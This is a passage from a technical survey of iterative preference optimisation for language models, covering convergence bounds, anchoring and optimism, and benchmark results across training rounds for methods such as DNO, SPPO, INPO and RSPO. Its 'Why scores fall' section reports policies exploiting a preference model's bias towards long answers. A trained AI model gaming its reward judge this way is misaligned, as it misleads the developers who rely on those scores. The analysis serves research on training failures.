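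However, the theorem's √T bound on the accumulated gap to the best policy has a very large multiplier. With a pull of weight λ = 0.01 and the most favourable values of the other constants, the multiplier exceeds 1.7 million, so the bound guarantees an average gap below 1 only after about 3 trillion rounds. The result shows that exploration can remove an exponential obstacle in principle, but it can't be used to estimate how long a training run needs to be.

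The same paper's BENPO has a bound that grows only as log T. It fits an explicit model of the preferences and assumes an oracle that solves the resulting game. KL regularization then makes the effect of an error proportional to its square, so an error of 0.1 has an effect of something like 0.01.

| Result | Policy covered | Errors included | What it assumes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, fixed reward | Best of T | Average fitting error | Poor coverage of π*; extreme fitted scores on unseen responses |
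| Gao and colleagues, win rates | Average | Average fitting error | Poor coverage of any policy |
| Xu and colleagues | Latest | Sampling, optimisation, targets | Targets that the model cannot represent; unbounded log-ratios |
| Rosset and colleagues | Next policy only | Sampling | Unrealisable targets; optimisation error; accumulation |
| Wu and colleagues | Average | None | All errors in the update |
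| *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, ENPO | Best of T | Sampling | Optimisation error; most unrealisable targets; fixed batch sizes |

### The average policy and the last policy

Developers deploy one model, usually the last, but most of these theorems concern an average or the best of the sequence. With a fixed reward, the unrolled sum describes the last policy, which is the result of a single exact update of size ηT on the reward plus the average error. Random errors therefore matter less as rounds accumulate, but steady errors persist. As T grows, the policy concentrates on whichever response has the highest sum of reward and average error, so one badly overrated response is enough to spoil it. Huang and colleagues' guarantee for the last policy avoids this by requiring every fit to stay within a small KL divergence of its exact target.

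Averaging matters more in a game. Policies that circle an equilibrium can each lose badly to some opponent while their mixture loses to none, because their weaknesses differ. Chen and colleagues compare how many rounds various methods need to reach a duality gap of δ. Plain mirror descent and SPPO need on the order of 1/δ² rounds, and this result applies to the average policy. Two regularised methods reach the same kind of target with their last policy, MPO in about 1/δ² rounds and EGPO in about 1/δ. These figures leave out constants and fitting errors.

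ONPO's guarantee covers the average policy, but the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues outputs the last one. Rosset and colleagues propose testing all the policies on validation data and deploying the best. This fits REBEL's guarantee well when the reward is fixed, but it may not help when preferences are cyclic, since every policy in the sequence could have a large gap.

### Anchoring and optimism

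In the three-response game, we can calculate how an error grows or shrinks over rounds. Near the equilibrium, win rates respond almost linearly to small changes in the policy, so each round multiplies the size of a small deviation by a fixed factor. That factor depends on a = 0.2η/√3. The table uses η = 2, which gives a ≈ 0.231, and follows a single deviation of 0.05 with no further errors. The anchored methods use a pull of 0.1 per round towards the equilibrium itself.

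| Update | Factor per round | Value for η = 2 | Deviation after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mirror descent | √(1 + a²) | 1.026 | 0.084 |
| Anchored, opponent π_t | √(0.9² + a²) | 0.929 | 0.011 |
| Anchored, opponent is the mixture | 0.9√(1 + a²) | 0.924 | 0.010 |
| Optimistic | √([1 + √(1 − 4a²)]/2) | 0.971 | 0.03 |

With plain updates, an old error rotates from one response to the next and grows, but anchoring makes it shrink toward zero. The third row corresponds to Nash-MD, a 2023 method by Munos and colleagues. It mixes the current and reference policies geometrically and uses the mixture as both the starting point and the opponent. Rosset and colleagues note that DNO can adopt the same scheme, which has a guarantee for the last policy.

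A larger step size η needs a stronger pull towards the reference. In this game, a pull of 0.1 with opponent π_t stops working when η exceeds 3.8, and INPO's pull of one third stops working above 6.5. INPO's nominal step size of 200 is far above that limit, but the actual steps in its short training runs are much smaller, so the calculation does not predict that they diverge.

Anchoring also introduces its own error, because the reference is usually the starting model rather than the equilibrium, which nobody knows in advance. With the starting policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) as the reference and λ = 0.05, the anchored game's equilibrium is about (0.388, 0.267, 0.345). Response c beats that policy 52.4% of the time, which gives a duality gap of 0.049. This is smaller than the starting policy's gap of 0.08 but almost three times the 0.017 gap that the steady fitting error of 0.05 caused.

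*COMAL* argues that earlier self-play methods either diverge or find the equilibrium of such a modified game. It proposes a meta-algorithm that can wrap around existing preference-optimisation methods, and proves that the last policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game. Moving the reference is one way to get this kind of convergence. If the anchored solution in the example becomes the new reference, solving the game again lowers the gap from 0.049 to 0.015. The timing of the move affects how errors accumulate. While the reference stays fixed, the pull toward it erases errors, but any error that remains when the reference moves becomes part of the new reference, and the pull then preserves it.

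Optimistic updates damp the rotation without needing a reference, because forecasting the next win rates counteracts the delay that makes plain updates overshoot. But they do not remove a steady error. If every round favours *a* by 0.05, the optimistic update settles at (0.333, 0.292, 0.375), the point that plain updates circle.

For ONPO, Zhang and colleagues state that the gap of the average policy after T exact rounds is at most 4√D/T, where D is the largest KL divergence between any policy and the starting one. This bound cannot hold for large D with the theorem's step size, which is at most ½. Suppose the starting model gives one response a probability of e^(−500), that response beats every other with certainty, and the others tie. The response's log-odds rise by about ¼ per round, so its probability remains negligible and the gap stays close to 1 for nearly 2,000 rounds. The stated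 bound, however, falls to 0.1 after 894 rounds. The usual argument at that step size gives a numerator of 4D instead of 4√D, which is consistent with the example. This bound falls to 0.1 after about 20,000 rounds, compared with 200,000 for plain updates.

The faster rate relies on win rates changing slowly because the policy changes slowly. Estimated win rates also change from round to round because of sampling noise, and a slowly changing policy does not reduce that noise. An optimistic method with only a few comparisons per prompt may therefore lose much of its theoretical advantage.

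Chen and colleagues prove a stronger result for optimistic multiplicative weights. After an initial period, the distance of the last policy from equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per round. With a per-round error b and a shrinking factor q, such a method would end within about b/(1 − q) of equilibrium, the same kind of floor as in the recursion for the failure rate. But the theorem requires an equilibrium that gives every response some probability. A nonsense string that loses to every other response has zero probability in any equilibrium, and a language model can write many such strings. The proven rate also depends on the cube of the smallest equilibrium probability, and that probability cannot exceed 10^(−450) for 100-token responses. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2024 result showing that, for a broad class of methods including this one, convergence of the last policy can be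 arbitrarily slow even with two actions.

### Refitting from stored feedback

Mirror descent carries errors into later rounds because its only record of past feedback is the current policy. Dual averaging keeps the feedback, as in *Policy as Data*, where Peng, Gordon and Brantley (2026) store actions from recent rounds with estimates of their advantages and train a score model on all of this data. The next policy is the softmax of the fitted score divided by a temperature, which decreases towards a positive minimum.

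If the regression runs to its minimum, each refit removes the previous round's fitting error, so only the latest error would remain in the unrolled sum instead of the total. But dividing by the temperature magnifies that error. At a temperature of 0.1, an error of 0.05 in the score shifts the log-probability by 0.5, which equals the ceiling for the steady error under a pull of 0.1 with η = 1. Dual averaging therefore helps most when errors vary between rounds. If every fit mis-scores the same kind of response, refitting repeats the error.

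Stored feedback also introduces error, because an action's advantage depends on the policy and old estimates go out of date as the policy changes. A longer window averages out more noise but includes more outdated estimates. Peng and colleagues balance the two effects with a window of about t^(2/3) rounds, or 100 rounds at round 1,000, provided the policy changes slowly enough. The average shortfall then approaches a floor at a rate of T^(−1/3), so reducing the gap above that floor tenfold takes a thousand times as many rounds.

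The floor has one part proportional to the final temperature and another proportional to √C times the sum of the fitting error and the bias in the advantage estimates. Neither part goes away with more rounds. C is finite only if the stored data include every action in every situation that the comparison policy reaches. If each token counted as an action, C would be at least the vocabulary size, so √C would be at least about 179 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Peng and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games, where it beat PPO on 14 of 20 tasks. They did not test it on language models.

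## Measured results over successive training rounds

Most published runs of these methods stop after three rounds. Scores usually rise over those rounds, though some level off or fall, and two runs that continued for longer both got worse. Besides AlpacaEval 2.0, the experiments mainly use Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, has a judge model compare responses with those of a reference model, but on 500 difficult user queries. MT-Bench gives a score out of 10 on 80 two-turn questions. AlpacaEval figures below are corrected for response length unless marked as raw. Judges and reference models differ between papers, so scores from different experiments are hard to compare.

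### Direct Nash Optimization with GPT-4o as teacher

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the practical version of DNO from its published description and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. The paper appeared in November 2026, but the runs date from 2024.

The DNO experiments used about 64,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, split into three parts, one per round. For each prompt, the policy generated five responses, and GPT-4o, the stronger model, added a sixth and rated all six from 0 to 6. Each round trained the policy on pairs whose ratings clearly differed, plus up to 30% of the previous round's pairs, a reuse step called look-back. In other runs, a larger open-weight model rated the responses. GPT-4o also judged the final AlpacaEval comparisons. Each configuration was run only once.

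| Model | Rated by | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Characters per response, start and round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | GPT-4o | 31.7 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 45.3 | 2,237 / 3,786 |
| Llama 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 31.7 | 37.4 | 40.0 | 40.1 | 2,237 / 3,185 |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o | 6.8 | 9.9 | 13.6 | 18.4 | 1,375 / 7,506 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral Large 2 | 6.8 | 16.4 | 14.3 | 16.3 | 1,375 / 7,699 |

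(Win rates are percentages against GPT-4o's responses.)

With GPT-4o as the rater, both models improved in every round, and Llama 8B ended above Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which scored 41.4%. Three passes of ordinary DPO over UltraFeedback's existing labels took Llama 8B only to 37.0%. With open-weight raters, Llama's gains had nearly stopped by the third round, and Mistral made all of its progress in the first. Even the GPT-4o-rated Mistral stopped improving after the second round when the opponent was an older model, GPT-4-0613, with scores of 33.6%, 38.7% and 38.2%.

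The steadiest gains therefore came when the same model served as teacher, rater, judge and opponent. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the trained model growing more similar to GPT-4o. More accurate ratings could also explain it, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

In the ablations, all on Llama 8B, the amount of data seemed to matter less than its source. In one group of runs, training on 1,815 selected pairs gave a score of 38.1%, compared with 36.6% for 148,764 pairs, though the smaller dataset had much wider rating gaps. In another group, removing GPT-4o's responses from the candidates lowered the final score from 43.9% to 37.0%.

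Removing look-back had a larger effect, lowering the score from 44.9% to 35.0% in the closest matched comparison. One hypothesis in the paper is that a model no longer trained on old pairs returns to behaviour that earlier rounds had penalised. The loss measures each gap from the newest policy, so the gap for an old pair starts again at zero and training repeats part of the old step. Look-back therefore does not correct earlier fitting errors, whereas refitting from stored feedback would.

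The length correction makes these ablations harder to interpret. It lowered the win rate by 6.6 points without look-back, where responses averaged 2,489 characters, but by only 0.2 points with look-back, where they averaged 4,342. A correction for judges' preference for long answers should lower the win rate more when responses are longer. Look-back raised the win rate by 3.5 points before the correction and 9.9 points after it.

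### XPO, INPO and DENPO

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* compares three methods over three rounds and repeats each training run three times. The baseline XPO (2025) encourages exploration by adding a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of the starting model's own responses. All runs start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and use 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts per round, with preferences from a Skywork reward model.

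In the table, GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval and GPT-4o mini judged Arena-Hard. Standard deviations across runs are in parentheses.

| Method | η | AlpacaEval, round 3 | Arena-Hard, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 28.6 | 36.4 |
| XPO | – | 40.8 (0.6) | 45.3 (2.6) |
| INPO | 133 | 45.8 (0.5) | 50.8 (1.9) |
| INPO | 267 | 44.2 (1.8) | 48.6 (2.0) |
| INPO | 533 | 39.6 (1.8) | 38.7 (2.4) |
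| INPO | 1,067 | 26.8 (1.6) | 17.7 (5.4) |
| DENPO | 133 | 44.3 (0.8) | 50.7 (2.1) |
| DENPO | 267 | 45.5 (0.9) | 53.1 (2.2) |
| DENPO | 533 | 47.5 (2.1) | 51.4 (3.0) |
| DENPO | 1,067 | 47.9 (1.5) | 55.1 (2.2) |

INPO's mean Arena-Hard score fell from 52.4 in round two to 50.8 in round three. That drop is smaller than the variation between runs, and INPO's other three scores rose slightly over the same round. Three rounds therefore give little evidence that INPO was getting worse.

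DENPO's best setting finished 4.3 points above INPO's on Arena-Hard, about 2.6 times the standard error implied by the three runs of each method. But the best settings were chosen from four per method using the same benchmarks as the reported results. At the default η of 133, the two methods tied. DENPO also needed 15.9 GPU-hours per round, more than twice INPO's 7.2.

The stronger result is that the methods responded differently to larger steps. At η = 1,067, INPO finished below the starting model on every benchmark in every run, while DENPO did better than at its default step size. The pull towards the reference policy, ηλ, also changed, from one third at the default to two thirds in the other settings. But both methods used the same values, so the pull alone cannot explain why only INPO collapsed.

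The paper reports one INPO run that continued to round six to match DENPO's computing budget. Its Arena-Hard score fell to 33.8 from 51.8 at its best earlier checkpoint, which put it below the starting model's 36.4. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 45.2 to 37.8 but stayed above the starting model's 28.6. This is only one run, but the Arena-Hard drop is nearly ten times the standard deviation at round three.

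### The 2024 comparisons

Wu and colleagues compared SPPO with iterative DPO and iterative IPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Each round used a different third of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model, supplied the training preferences, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the AlpacaEval responses. The table also includes GSM8K, a set of school math problems with known answers.

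| Method | AlpacaEval, rounds 1–3 | Characters per response | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 24.8 / 26.9 / 28.5 | 1,855 / 2,019 / 2,163 | 43.8 / 44.4 / 42.7 |
| Iterative DPO | 23.8 / 24.2 / 22.3 | 1,723 / 2,028 / 2,189 | 40.3 / 40.0 / 32.3 |
| Iterative IPO | 23.8 / 21.1 / 20.1 | 1,693 / 2,660 / 2,760 | 43.8 / 39.2 / 37.5 |

The starting model scored 17.1% on AlpacaEval and 41.9% on GSM8K, with responses averaging 1,676 characters. All three methods raised the AlpacaEval score in the first round, but only SPPO kept raising it. Its Arena-Hard score also rose each round, from 12.6 to 18.7, 20.4 and 23.3. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPPO's AlpacaEval scores were 31.7%, 35.2% and 38.8%.

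DPO's decline is less certain than it appears in the table. The company Snorkel built a separate three-round DPO model from the same starting model, using the same preference model, and it scored 26.4%, 4 points above the DPO run in the table. Implementation and tuning can therefore change the score by more than the 1.9 points that DPO lost between its second and third rounds.

Gao and colleagues used REBEL to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds, with the whole UltraFeedback prompt set and the ArmoRM reward model each time. The starting model scored 22.9% on AlpacaEval and 22.3 on Arena-Hard. Over the three rounds, AlpacaEval scores were 48.3%, 50.0% and 49.7%, but Arena-Hard scores fell from 34.5 to 30.4 and then 30.0. MT-Bench scores fell from 8.13 to 8.01. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training prompts. They also changed the step size each round, so the starting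 policy was not the only difference between rounds.

### Adding a pull towards the starting model

SPPO's steady improvement did not continue when Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, repeated the Mistral experiment for up to nine rounds. The third of the nine policies was the best, at 29.2%, close to the 28.5% that Wu and colleagues had reported.

RSPO adds a penalty to the SPPO loss for moving away from the starting model π_ref. The rest of the loss stays the same, so comparing the two methods comes close to isolating the effect of the penalty. Reverse KL, the penalty used throughout the theory, is KL(π‖π_ref), and forward KL is KL(π_ref‖π). Self-BLEU measures how much several responses to one prompt overlap, so a lower value means more variety.

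| Penalty | AlpacaEval, rounds 1–3 | Self-BLEU, round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 24.8 / 26.9 / 28.5 | 0.758 |
| Reverse KL | 25.5 / 32.3 / 34.2 | 0.691 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 23.2 / 27.9 / 35.4 | 0.714 |
| Chi-squared | 26.7 / 28.8 / 30.0 | 0.739 |

Reverse KL added nearly 6 points by round three and also reduced the later decline. The gain was smaller on other models, at 4.9 points on Llama-3-8B and 1.3 on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Tang and colleagues tuned the type and strength of the penalty for each model, so the comparison with SPPO's default settings favors their method.

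A stronger reverse-KL penalty made responses longer, even though the starting model's responses were shorter than SPPO's. The penalty therefore did not work by keeping responses short.

### Why scores fall

Exploitation of the preference model has the most direct support, which comes from the IPO results. PairRM ranked each new IPO policy above the previous one, and the third above SPPO's third. Over the same rounds, IPO's length-corrected score from GPT-4 Turbo fell and its responses became 63% longer. Wu and colleagues infer that IPO exploited PairRM's bias towards long answers. They chose each method's hyperparameters by PairRM win rate, which may have encouraged this exploitation.

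Length does not explain DPO's result, because DPO's third policy scored 6 points lower than SPPO's with responses of about the same length. DPO also lost almost 8 points in one round on GSM8K, where a judge's preferences cannot affect the score. This is evidence against a simple bias in the benchmark judge, but it does not rule out a flawed preference model, because optimizing for one can also reduce a policy's mathematical skill.

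In the RSPO experiments on Llama-3-8B, replacing PairRM with an 8-billion-parameter preference model brought SPPO to about the same score as adding the reverse-KL penalty. Making both changes added only 0.44 points, according to the paper. If the penalty and the better preference model can substitute for each other, the penalty may help mainly by keeping the policy where PairRM's judgements are reliable. These are final scores, however, so they do not show whether a better preference model would prevent the decline in later rounds.

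The timing of several declines is consistent with overfitting to repeated prompts. REBEL began reusing prompts in round two, when its Arena-Hard score dropped. The nine-round SPPO run had only three prompt sets, so it began repeating them in round four, just after producing its best policy. INPO's six rounds required 120,000 prompts, nearly twice as many as UltraFeedback contains, so that run must also have repeated some if it used only that dataset. But DPO and IPO declined even with fresh prompts in every round, so repetition cannot be the only cause, though it may make a decline worse.

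Drift from the starting model is harder to treat as a separate explanation because every improvement requires some drift, so the question is whether drift that the preferences do not justify causes the harm. RSPO shows that a penalty on drift can help, yet INPO includes such a penalty and still collapsed by round six. INPO's penalty was weak, however. At the λ of 0.0025 used in its two best settings, a win-rate advantage of 0.1 justifies multiplying a response's odds by e^40, so the penalty would permit almost any change that training could produce.

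The evidence for accumulated fitting error is mostly indirect, because none of these papers reports how closely each round matched its target. The best clue is INPO's collapse at large η. INPO kept the 70% of pairs with the widest reward margins, and its fixed target can overshoot on pairs selected this way, with the overshoot growing as η increases. DENPO fits estimated win rates instead, which could explain its stability, though its other changes may also have contributed.

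### An experiment to separate the causes

A first step would be to evaluate the saved policies from a run with declining results on new prompts, using both the training judge and an independent one. If the training judge's scores rise while the independent judge's fall, the policy is exploiting its judge. If the training judge's scores rise on the training prompts but fall on new ones, the policy is overfitting. If both judges' scores fall on new prompts and the training judge's scores don't rise on the training prompts either, fitting error is the more likely cause.

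Those patterns can overlap, so a stronger test would change one possible cause at a time. Researchers could take one policy from just before the decline, such as INPO's after round three, and continue training it in five ways. One branch would keep the same training setup, and each of the others would make a single change: unseen prompts, a better preference model, a stronger pull towards the starting model, or numerical win-rate targets with enough gradient steps to fit them on held-out pairs. Since all five branches would share the same earlier training, a difference between them would point to the change that caused it.

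Tang and colleagues tested parts of this design. They varied the penalty, tried a stronger preference model, and trained another SPPO model repeatedly on the same third of the prompts. They did not combine these changes in one experiment or measure the fitting error. Their explanation, over-optimisation of the preference model, remains a hypothesis. The six-round INPO run had no branches.

At INPO's measured 7.2 GPU-hours per round, running five three-round branches three times each would take about 320 GPU-hours, or 40 hours on one machine with eight H100s. The branch with extra gradient steps would add to that, but compute is not the main obstacle.
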